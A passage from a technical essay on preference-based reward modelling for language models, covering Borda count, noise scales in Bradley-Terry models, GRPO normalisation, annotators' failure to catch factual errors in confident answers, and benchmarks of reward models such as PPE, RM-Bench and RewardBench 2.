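The case for B is much stronger if the responses are recipes, with A written as numbered steps, B as a plain paragraph and C as a chatty essay. Everyone ranks the paragraph first or second, while 45% of people rank the numbered steps last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, and they report the usual criticism that it rewards blandness. A developer who can serve only one recipe could reasonably choose the paragraph. Anyone who thinks the majority should decide would object, although the choice doesn't give anyone an incorrect recipe.

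Moral comparisons may also be misreported. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters can gain under Borda count by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the options are three positions on the death penalty: that it is never justified (A), justified only for mass murder (B), or justified for any murder (C). If the 55% who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's winning total falls from 1.45 to 0.90, C's rises to 1.00, and A wins with 1.10. Members of a public panel who care about the outcome might do this, but contractors who work separately for an hourly wage have little reason to.

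### Which pairs annotators see

C was nobody's first choice, but it decided the contest. With A and B alone, A would have won by 55 to 45.

Halpern and colleagues show that the Borda theorem also holds when some responses appear more often than others, provided the Borda count gives more weight to the common ones. When developers draw both responses in each pair from the same pool, B outscores A if C makes up more than a tenth of the pool, and A comes first if C makes up less. The annotators' opinions are the same in both cases, and C's share depends mostly on how often the starting language model writes chatty essays.

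*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fitted reward depends on the model that generated the responses, because it implicitly compares each response with the others in the training data. The paper proposes learning a *preference model* instead, which takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model could predict that 55% of people prefer A to B and that everyone prefers B to C, whatever the mixture of responses in the training data. Its predictions would still not show whether the 45% who prefer B to A are mistaken.

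Near-duplicates cause the same problem. A language model may produce 20 paraphrases of one wrong dose, and each paraphrase is one more response that the others are compared with. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. The remedy requires a measure of closeness, which is awkward for doses because "4 grams" and "8 grams" differ by one character, while two correct answers can share hardly any words.

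Real datasets are far from meeting the theorem's assumptions. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses a version of the HelpSteer3 preference data in which 22,112 of the 22,756 prompts have only one distinct pair of responses. Borda count and majority vote agree when there is only one pair, so any conflict between them must come from what the network generalizes across prompts. For example, it might learn from many recipes that people rarely dislike plain paragraphs.

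This sharing between prompts can also break guarantees that Borda count provides. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues about reward models that score a response as a weighted sum of fixed features, with learned weights. Such a model can reverse a preference that every annotator shares, because the weights that best fit the rest of the data may get that pair of responses wrong. So the Borda theorem is better evidence of the loss's target than of what a particular trained network will do.

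### Gap and noise

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model also assumes that choices are equally random for every prompt. Khorasani and colleagues start from a version that gives each prompt its own *noise scale*, *q*(*x*):

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

For a given reward gap, a larger noise scale *q* brings the probability closer to one half. Multiplying the gap and *q* by the same factor leaves the probability unchanged, so binary choices identify only their ratio. A gap of 0.85 with *q* = 1 produces a 70:30 split, and so does a gap of 3.4 with *q* = 4. The first might describe two soup recipes that are about equally good, and the second two doses, one of them dangerous, that annotators can barely tell apart. A standard reward model sets *q* to 1 everywhere, so it learns a gap of 0.85 for both pairs.

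To separate the gap from the noise scale, one needs a quantity in known reward units. Khorasani and colleagues get theirs from annotators' ratings of how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale from 1 to 3. They turn each rating into a margin, the amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the other's, and train on

$$\Gamma = \frac{\text{gap} - \text{margin}}{q(x)}$$

Suppose the same pair appears twice, with margins of 1 and 3 and Γ values of 1.5 and 0.5. Raising the margin by 2 lowers Γ by 1, so *q* must be 2. The gap is then 2 × 1.5 + 1 = 4.

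They prove that, in general, the values of Γ determine the noise scale and the gaps if and only if the margins cannot all be reproduced by giving each response one fixed number and taking differences. A single comparison between two different responses never meets this condition, since two numbers with the right difference always exist. The repeated pair above does meet it, because no two numbers can differ by both 1 and 3. Three responses, each compared with the other two, can also meet it. If A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 1, no three numbers fit. If A instead beats C by 2, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 fit, and the noise scale remains unknown.

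The condition almost never holds in the data. By their own count, which excludes records that compare a response with itself, it holds for none of HelpSteer2's 6,765 prompts and 12 of HelpSteer3's 22,756. The theorem also takes the values of Γ as given, but a dataset contains only choices and ratings.

Their practical method therefore combines information across prompts. They train five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measure each pair's gap with the model that hasn't seen its prompt. They then train a small network to predict a noise scale between 0.5 and 2 from features of the prompt, freeze it, and train the final language model with a variant of DPO. The best version also divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length, since they show that differences in length alone can make the fitted scale vary between prompts.

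With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the version with a learned noise scale beat ordinary DPO on 65.3% of 800 test prompts, counting ties as half. With the scale fixed at one and everything else the same, the figure was 56.6%. The learned-scale version beat the fixed-scale version 57.7% of the time. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 instructions judged by GPT-4.1, the length-adjusted win rates against a common reference model were 21.6% with the learned scale, 17.8% with the fixed scale and 16.4% for DPO.

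Letting the scale vary seems to help, though the main results come from a single random seed, and the judge on the 800 prompts was itself a reward model. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show that the fitted scale measures annotators' noise, and that it may also reflect difficult tasks, unclear prompts or errors in the auxiliary models.

They also checked whether strength ratings contain useful information. They set aside one annotator's vote on each pair and looked at pairs on which the remaining annotators agreed. The vote they set aside matched the others 96.4% of the time when those annotators expressed weak preferences, and always when they expressed moderate or strong ones. This is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues had already dropped outlying scores and discarded widely split pairs when they built the dataset. Those steps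 would usually have removed a vote that went against two fairly strong preferences.

Even if we measured the noise scale perfectly, we would not know the cause when annotators' choices on a prompt look random. The annotators may be guessing at a fact, or they may have different tastes.

### Data that could separate error from taste

When choosing B is an error, the 30% who choose it may be different people each time, because everyone makes occasional mistakes, or the same people, because they share a misconception. The table compares both kinds of error with a real difference in taste.

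| Extra data | Everyone slips 30% of the time | 30% share a misconception | 30% have another taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people judge the same pair again | 58% repeat their choice | Nearly all repeat it | Nearly all repeat it |
| Same people judge related prompts | No lasting groups | The same people make related errors | The same people show related tastes |
| Response times | Probably slow, if people slip because they are unsure | Possibly quick on both sides | Possibly quick on both sides |
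| A known answer | Shows who was wrong | Shows who was wrong | Doesn't exist |

A person who picks A with probability 0.7 each time has a 58% chance of giving the same answer twice (0.49 for A twice plus 0.09 for B twice). Labels from new people are less useful than repeated labels from the same person, because they only measure the 70:30 split again.

To follow the same people across several comparisons, developers need to keep annotators' identities, or at least anonymous codes for them. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, a population that doesn't care looks exactly like one that is strongly and evenly divided. Two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the mixture of types in the population, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. In some models, asking people to pick the best of three responses also provides much more information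 than pairs do. But a group that consistently prefers 6 grams would show up as a type, just like a group that prefers paragraphs.

Some reward models try to do without annotator identities by predicting a distribution of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose one such method, which treats a wide distribution as a sign that hidden context is affecting the choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) spreads each response's score over a fixed set of ratings and argues that a distribution with several peaks can represent disagreement among annotators. Its method can also use labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie the ratings to absolute quality, which would help when both doses in a pair are wrong. But a distribution with two peaks doesn't show whether one of the groups of annotators is mistaken.

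Response times can add information about the strength of a preference, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. But some people are fast at everything, and long answers take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's own choices, and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster choices. On synthetic data, it needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The response times were simulated from models in which faster choices do indicate stronger preferences, so the experiment shows the possible gain if that assumption holds. Response times also don't measure whether a choice is correct, since someone who is confidently wrong about paracetamol would answer quickly too.

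Kaufmann and colleagues use agreement among annotators as another sign of how strong a preference is. That is risky for tastes and moral views, because people can disagree about the death penalty while all feeling strongly about it.

Developers need questions with known answers to tell a misconception from a taste. They can mix these in with the other questions and estimate how often each annotator is right. If errors are independent, the best way to combine votes on a factual question with two possible answers is to weight each vote by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the annotator is right. One annotator who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, and an annotator who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight. The method assumes that people who do well on the test questions also do well on the others. This is more plausible if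 both sets are about drug doses than if the test questions are about arithmetic and the others are about drug doses. No format for a recipe is the correct one, so a developer who scored annotators against the majority's taste would only give less weight to everyone who likes paragraphs.

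## Mixing inside a comparison and mixing across prompts

A pooled reward model mixes standards in two ways. When one response is more accurate and the other is better written, the annotator has to weigh accuracy against writing to give a single label. Developers also train one model on comparisons about doses, recipes and the death penalty. Training a separate reward model on medical prompts would end the mixing across prompts, but it would not stop an annotator from preferring a wrong dose in a tidy table to the correct dose in a rambling paragraph.

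### One label for two qualities

Suppose that when two answers differ only in correctness, 60% of annotators choose the correct one, which is a reward gap of 0.41. When two answers differ only in format, 75% choose the better format, which is a gap of 1.10. Suppose also that the reward is the sum of a part for correctness and a part for format. If A is correct but badly formatted and B is wrong but well formatted, then

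$$r(B) - r(A) = 1.10 - 0.41 = 0.69$$

and B wins two times in three. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, optimisation raises those odds to the tenth power, so they become about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. Yet most annotators prefer correct answers when nothing else differs.

A language model that can write a correct and well-formatted answer will avoid this trade-off, because that answer scores higher than both A and B. It scores 0.41 higher than B, which favours it by about 58 to 1 after optimisation. But the starting model may rarely give the correct answer. If it's right only 1% of the time, regardless of format, it will be right about 37% of the time at the optimum, while nearly all its answers will be well formatted. Some qualities, such as admitting uncertainty and sounding confident, are also hard to combine.

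In this example, format counts for 2.7 times as much as correctness. That ratio reflects how consistently annotators choose, and is a poor measure of how much an error would hurt the user. A wrong dose lowers the reward by only 0.41 because annotators often miss it. If pharmacists judged the same answers and chose the correct dose 95% of the time, correctness would raise the reward by 2.94, and A would beat B 86% of the time.

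People may not add qualities up like this. Perhaps a fifth of annotators spot the error and always reject the wrong answer, while the rest miss it and pick at random unless the formats differ. This would also produce the 60% preference for correctness. Between A and B, the four fifths who missed the error would choose by format, and three quarters of them would pick B, so B would win 60% of the time. After optimisation, the odds would still favour the wrong answer, but by 58 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1.

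### Why prompts need not interfere

The Bradley-Terry loss only ever compares responses to the same prompt. Its sum over the dataset can therefore be split up by prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_x \mathcal{L}_x\big(r(x,\cdot)\big)$$

Each term covers the comparisons for only one prompt *x*. If the reward model is flexible enough to give any score to any response, training can minimise each term without affecting the others. Halpern and colleagues make this assumption when they derive the Borda result one prompt at a time. Such a model could learn that numbered steps are good in a proof and bad in a sonnet, as two separate reward models would.

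The next stage of training also separates by prompt, because the KL-penalised optimum for each prompt depends only on β, the starting model and the scores for that prompt. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, pooling across prompts would do no harm. Anyone who argues that a pooled reward model forces one standard on mathematics and poetry therefore has to explain which of these conditions fails in practice.

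This reply doesn't help with mixing inside a comparison. The annotator has already traded one quality against another before any model sees the label.

### Sharing one network

The condition that most obviously fails is unlimited data. Developers often have only one comparison for every two responses, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. By contrast, a public ranking of 130 language models drew on more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. A single comparison is not enough to estimate a separate score for each response, so the network has to predict scores from features of the prompt and the response.

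Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable network will learn the true reward gaps as comparisons accumulate, if a single true reward exists and changes smoothly with the features. The features include the prompt, so the true reward can favour numbered steps in proofs but not in sonnets. However, the guaranteed rate of learning slows as the number of features grows, and language models often supply thousands of them.

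Before the network has learned enough, a reward model can wrongly apply a preference from one kind of prompt to another. Suppose it uses a single weight for bullet points across all prompts. Nine tenths of the comparisons concern practical advice, where 75% of annotators prefer bullet points, and one tenth concern poems, where only 25% do. The best single weight matches the overall share of 70%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85 in favor of bullet points, so the model wrongly predicts that most people prefer poems with bullet points.

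A second weight that applied only to poems would fix this. Real networks can easily distinguish a poem from practical advice, so they could learn the exception, but only with enough comparisons of poems. Halpern and colleagues explain that a restricted model favours the differences that appear in many comparisons or have a large effect on the loss. Moral questions made up about 1% of the labelled InstructGPT prompts, so a reward model trained on that mixture might well score answers to them partly by patterns learned from other kinds of prompts.

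Sharing across prompts can also help. If a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons of recipes that people dislike rambling, this will probably also hold for the few medical answers it sees. Experiments are needed to show whether training on mathematics helps or harms chat, and researchers have found that factual training data somewhat affects how reward models score political statements.

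### How far training moves each answer

Even if the reward model predicts annotators' choices perfectly on every prompt, the pooled score still determines how far the language model moves on each one. Optimisation multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores, and developers normally use the same β for all prompts.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer an argument against the death penalty and 40% prefer one in favour. The reward gap is then 0.41. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model argues against the death penalty about 98% of the time. If the starting model had argued against it only 10% of the time, the trained model would do so 86.5% of the time.

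Exactly the same happens to a correct dose that 60% of annotators chose, and there it is welcome. A developer could set β to 1 to keep the moral answers at 60:40, but the model would then give the wrong dose four times in ten. No single β preserves the moral split and also nearly eliminates the wrong dose. (A developer who thinks the majority should simply decide moral questions might be content with 98:2.)

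The scale of the scores also varies between prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) took a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons, scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts, and plotted each response's score against its rank among the 100. On most prompts the scores were not evenly spread, and the degree of unevenness varied by prompt. The sample is small, but it suggests that moving up ten places can raise the score a lot on one prompt and hardly at all on another.

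### Normalising within a group

Some training methods discard the size of the gaps. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of *G* answers, and GRPO turns their rewards into *advantages*, which set how strongly training pushes each answer up or down:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation of its rewards, a measure of how widely they are spread.

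Suppose four answers about paracetamol have rewards of 4, 4, 0 and 0, because two of them give a dangerous dose. Four recipes have rewards of 2.1, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.0, because annotators slightly prefer numbered steps. Subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives both groups advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training then pushes the language model toward numbered steps, which annotators prefer 52.5% of the time, as strongly as it pushes the model away from dangerous doses.

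Vojnovic and Yun (2025) work out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* where such training settles. In groups of two, the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal, so only the order of the rewards matters. In very large groups, if A has a higher reward than B and the starting model gives A with probability *p*, the trained model gives A with probability

$$\pi(A) = \frac{2\beta^2 p + 1 + \sqrt{1 + 4\beta^2 p(1-p)}}{2(1+\beta^2)}$$

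The formula no longer contains the rewards themselves. The table shows how often the model would give the higher-scoring answer if β were 0.1 and both answers started out equally likely.

| Reward gap | Annotators who prefer that answer | Ordinary objective | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| 0.41 | 60% | 98.3% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
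| 4.60 | 99% | Over 99.9% | 95.2% | 99.8% |

Normalisation explains why the GRPO figures are the same in every row, but it doesn't account for all the differences between columns, because GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model also has a different form. (Vojnovic and Yun ignore clipping, which limits the size of each update.) If developers subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the size of the gap matters again.

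Developers often use GRPO where a program marks answers right or wrong. The division is less troubling there because every difference is between a right answer and a wrong one, so it never magnifies a trivial difference. It does change which problems the model learns most from. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that if *k* of *G* answers are right, the strength of the update is proportional to √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G* with the division and to the square of that without it. With the division, the update when one answer in eight is right is 66% as strong as the update for an even split. Without it, the figure is 44%. The division therefore gives more weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that it raises these problems' share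 of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

A reward model's scores contain noise as well as real differences in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation gives every prompt the same total variance, so training mostly amplifies noise where the answers are about equally good. When the researchers removed this division while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its creative-writing score on another benchmark rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. The division made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. Another language model judged the AlpacaEval answers, so the gains show that the judge preferred the new answers. They don't show whether the trained model had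 become less one-sided on matters of taste.

Removing the division isn't always safe, though. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen models to call software tools, adding a reward for correct calls to a reward for the required format. With ordinary GRPO, 76.3% of outputs had the right format. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0%, although accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%. The researchers blame unstable training. Their own method, which normalises the two rewards separately, reached 80.7% on format and 32.8% on accuracy.

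Another option is to divide by a standard deviation taken from a longer record of rewards. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) sorts users into groups with similar preferences and normalises each reward by that group's past rewards. A recipe prompt whose answers are all about equally good would then produce a small update, because the group's record includes prompts with larger differences in reward. But if the group has only weak preferences on every prompt, the division will still magnify them.

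Vojnovic and Yun's results are theoretical, but there is some evidence that trained models follow such predictions. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for being different. It predicts that dividing by the standard deviation can shift a model's split of probability between two answers by up to 0.19, and 9-billion-parameter models trained this way came within 0.01 of the predicted split.

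### Putting prompts on a common scale

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt does not affect ordinary training, but it matters when developers compare scores across prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a large pool of responses as training data. If every recipe scores two points higher than it should, the selection will include too many recipes.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies this problem in six reward models. On a set of prompts whose average human ratings hardly differed, 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores was between prompts. On an older dataset, where average ratings did differ between prompts, subtracting each prompt's average score made the selected responses worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The scores evidently contained some useful information about which prompts had better answers,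 even though the loss for comparisons doesn't require it.

Absolute ratings can provide a common scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models with and without a term that pulls the average score for each prompt towards its average human rating. With 1.7-billion-parameter models, the term raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points but lowered accuracy within prompts from 76.1% to 75.3%. *WildReward* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict satisfaction levels on one global scale gave more comparable scores across prompts than conventional reward models.

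Developers could also ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts, such as whether an answer about paracetamol serves its user better than a recipe serves another. Sun and colleagues find that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. They argue that mixing prompts can make labels more accurate, because two answers from the same language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, and people make more mistakes when the difference is small. In one of their examples, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the standard deviation of the answers' quality doubles, they label 77.8% correctly. Pairing answers from different prompts increases the typical difference in a similar way, since some prompts get better answers than others.

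Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons of helpfulness or harmlessness and used each model to pick the best of 500 responses. Models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt comparisons. The improvement was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and small when they were very different.

However, the annotators in these experiments were simulated by another reward model, which scores responses to all prompts on one scale. This setup builds in the assumption that answers to different prompts are comparable, which is in doubt for doses, recipes and moral arguments. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) acknowledges that cross-prompt comparison depends on such a scale and may fail if the reward changes sharply between prompts.

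With human annotators, a cross-prompt comparison could show how serious an error is. A pharmacist might say that a chatty recipe is a much better answer than a dangerous dose, which would give the reward model more information than a close vote between two doses. Comparing across prompts wouldn't help an annotator who can't spot the wrong dose.

The argument that pooling across prompts is harmless also fails for cross-prompt comparisons, because each one puts the scores for two prompts into the same term of the loss. If developers pair responses at random from the whole dataset, the Borda count of each response includes its comparisons with responses to other prompts. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer a forthright argument against the death penalty to a cautious one, but annotators prefer the cautious argument to lentil recipes more often than they prefer the forthright one to them. Even a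 fully flexible reward model could then score the cautious argument higher because of the comparisons with recipes.

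## How well pooled reward models identify correct answers

Annotators can only mark down the errors they notice, so a reward model trained on their choices may score a confident mistake as highly as a correct answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, carried out an early test of how much facts count in people's overall judgments. They collected 900 texts that summarised news articles, described products or answered how-to questions, most of them by four language models of the time. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether it contained any of ten errors:

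- factual mistakes, misrepresenting the request, or self-contradiction
- irrelevance, repetition, poor formatting, or faulty grammar and spelling
- refusing a reasonable request, acting as if the chatbot were a person, or harmful content

The researchers then used a Lasso regression, which predicts the overall rating from the errors and sets the weight of unhelpful predictors to zero. Six kinds of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual mistakes and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less. The four kinds of error with zero weight each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the result doesn't mean that people are indifferent to harmful content.

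The low weight on factual mistakes may partly reflect unreliable measurement, so it doesn't prove that people care little about facts. A regression tends to underestimate the effect of anything that people measure unreliably, and crowdworkers agreed less about factual mistakes (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Raters can recognize a refusal by reading it, but they have to look up facts.

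### Errors in confident answers

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether the tone of an answer affects which errors people notice. They gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and crowdworkers again marked the errors. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table excludes refusals.

| Tone | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
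|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors in authoritative answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked errors in the authoritative answers less than a third as often as in the cautious ones. Annotators who judged answers only by the errors they noticed would therefore have preferred the authoritative answers.

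The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, which evidently weren't enough. The researchers' own figures are less certain, because they knew what they were testing for. Also, if they split the 300 answers evenly among the experiment's five sets of instructions, the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about seven answers. Cautious answers were also shorter, which left less room for mistakes. But neither the uncertainty nor the difference in length explains why the crowdworkers found so few of the errors in authoritative answers.

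### When judged correctness matches judged quality

In a larger dataset, by contrast, annotators seem to have cared about correctness more than anything else. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 for overall helpfulness and for four narrower qualities. Across 21,362 responses, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) later added direct comparisons of the two responses to each prompt. Annotators' preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness.

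Both findings can hold if annotators mark down only the errors they detect. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a factual error, and annotators notice the error in four of them. They rate those four as incorrect and unhelpful, and the other 96 as correct and helpful. Judged correctness then matches judged helpfulness perfectly, but the correlation between judged helpfulness and actual correctness is only 0.41. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score the 16 wrong answers that annotators missed as highly as the correct ones.

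The way annotators gave the ratings probably raised the correlation too. In HelpSteer2, the same people rated correctness and helpfulness. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers who had just checked a text for errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't. The influence also seems to run the other way. When the researchers showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question, they marked it as less factual, although a true statement doesn't become false by being irrelevant. (HelpSteer2's correctness scale also covers completeness, and an answer with important information missing is almost bound to be less helpful.)

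Individual ratings give another reason to doubt that annotators reliably detect errors. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, examined a version of HelpSteer2 that keeps each annotator's rating. Annotators' correctness ratings differed by at least two points for 42.0% of responses, and their helpfulness ratings for 43.5%. Annotators who reliably detected errors would probably agree more about correctness, which has an independent standard, than about helpfulness.

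Better instructions could help. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues told annotators to put correctness ahead of formatting and clarity, second only to following the user's instructions, and to search the internet when unsure. But an annotator who reads a wrong dose in a confident paragraph may not doubt it, and so may not check it.

The later filtering could make matters worse. As in the later HelpSteer3 data, the researchers dropped outlying preferences and discarded pairs on which annotators were widely split, which raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.84. If only one annotator in four looks up the dose, that person's vote is the most likely to be dropped.

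### Separating correctness from style

Testing whether a reward model recognises correct answers requires labels that don't depend on whether annotators liked the answers. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes a 2024 test that includes such labels, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It was built by LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. One part of PPE contains 16,038 comparisons by visitors to the site. The other contains 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and instruction following. Four language models supplied 32 responses to each prompt, and an answer key or a program determined which were correct.

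Reward models' scores on the two halves can differ widely. A baseline that favours longer responses matched visitors' choices on 59.8% of hard prompts, more often than five of the 13 reward models did. On the correctness half it scored 46%, slightly worse than guessing, and on programming only 31%, so the longer program was usually the wrong one. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, one of the five reward models that matched visitors' choices less often than the baseline, came second among the reward models on correctness, with 64%. A developer who chose a reward model only for its agreement with people could have rejected one of the better models for identifying correct answers.

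RM-Bench measures the influence of style more directly. It varies the style of right and wrong responses separately, so that the right response has the more attractive style in the easy condition and the wrong one does in the hard condition. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports results for many reward models. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a strong open model, chose the right response in 92.1% of easy cases, 80.0% of normal ones and 54.0% of hard ones. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters fell from 88.9% in easy cases to 42.1% in hard ones, so it chose the wrong response more often than not when that response had the more attractive style.

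JudgeBench draws its pairs from difficult tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Its wrong answers tend to be hard to detect, so a reward model with no bias towards style can still score poorly because it can't solve the problems.

### RewardBench 2 and its Ties test

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) covers six domains with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased and from real users. In every domain except Ties, the reward model scores four responses, of which one is right, and passes if that one gets the highest score. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time. This format is stricter than choosing between two responses. A reward model that ranks the right response above any single wrong one 80% of the time would rank it above all three only about 51% of the time if the three results were independent.

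| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must recognise | How the researchers checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | The response that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program |
| Math | 183 | The correct solution | Majority vote, then manual checks |
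| Safety | 450 | The response that complies or refuses appropriately | Written criteria and manual checks |
| Focus | 495 | The response that stays on topic | Checks of the method used to create off-topic responses |
| Ties | 102 | Every right answer to a question with several | Manual checks |

The factuality labels are the weakest test of truth of these. The researchers checked some of them by hand, but an error that both language models missed could still pass as correct.

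Ties tests whether a reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones without scoring some right answers much higher than others. One of its questions asks for a colour of the rainbow. The score combines whether every right answer ranks above every wrong one and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers.

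Suppose a reward model gives "red" a score of 5, "green" 4 and "brown" 2, where "red" and "green" are right and "brown" is wrong. Both right answers score higher than the wrong one, and the gap between them is 1, smaller than the gap of 2 between "green" and "brown", so both conditions hold. If "green" instead scores 3, the order is still correct, but the gap between the right answers is 2 and the gap between "green" and "brown" is only 1.

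The second condition matters because optimisation doesn't distinguish between these gaps. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a gap of 2 makes "red" nearly 500 million times as likely as "green". A language model trained on these scores would answer "red" almost every time, although "green" is equally correct.

With Bradley-Terry scores, the condition holds when annotators choose right answers over wrong ones more consistently than they choose one right answer over another. A well-fitted reward model would not meet the condition in the earlier example, where annotators chose the better format more consistently than the correct answer.

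The table shows Malik and colleagues' results for four systems. Skywork-Reward-V2 and the Llama 70B model are ordinary reward models, while LMUnit and Gemini 2.5 Pro are language models used as judges.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | Llama 70B reward model | LMUnit (Qwen 72B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 81.3 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3 | 41.9 | 54.4 | 61.9 |
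| Math | 77.6 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.4 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 86.5 | 96.8 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 88.3 | 90.1 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

Skywork-Reward-V2 had the best average score, but its results varied widely by category. It recognised off-topic answers almost perfectly but failed a third of the tests of precise instructions, where a short program can find the right response. LMUnit did better than Skywork on factuality, Gemini did much better in mathematics, and the larger Llama model did better on Ties. The average also gives the 102 Ties prompts as much weight as the 495 Focus prompts.

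More recent scores also vary by task. In September 2026, Wang, He and colleagues tested a reward model that was built on an 8-billion-parameter language model and produces a distribution of scores. When it selected the best of several responses in the correctness half of PPE, it scored 69.4% on programming, 62.9% on instruction following, 60.9% on general knowledge, 50.8% on mathematics and 44.7% on graduate-level science. LMArena's length baseline had scored 42.0% on the same science questions in 2024. If both groups calculated the score in the same way, the newer model did only 2.7 points better.

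Letting it skip the 30% of choices about which it was least certain raised its score in mathematics by 6.2 points, but in programming by only 1.0. (The paper also claims that the model outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on JudgeBench. Its own results table contradicts this, with 58.6 for the new model, 59.8 for GPT-4o and 64.8 for Claude.)

### A pooled reward model that did well

Skywork-Reward-V2 is the best evidence that one pooled score can handle both correctness and style. Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using only the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Their data came from more than 40 public sources and covered many kinds of task. The best model led all other open reward models on seven benchmarks.

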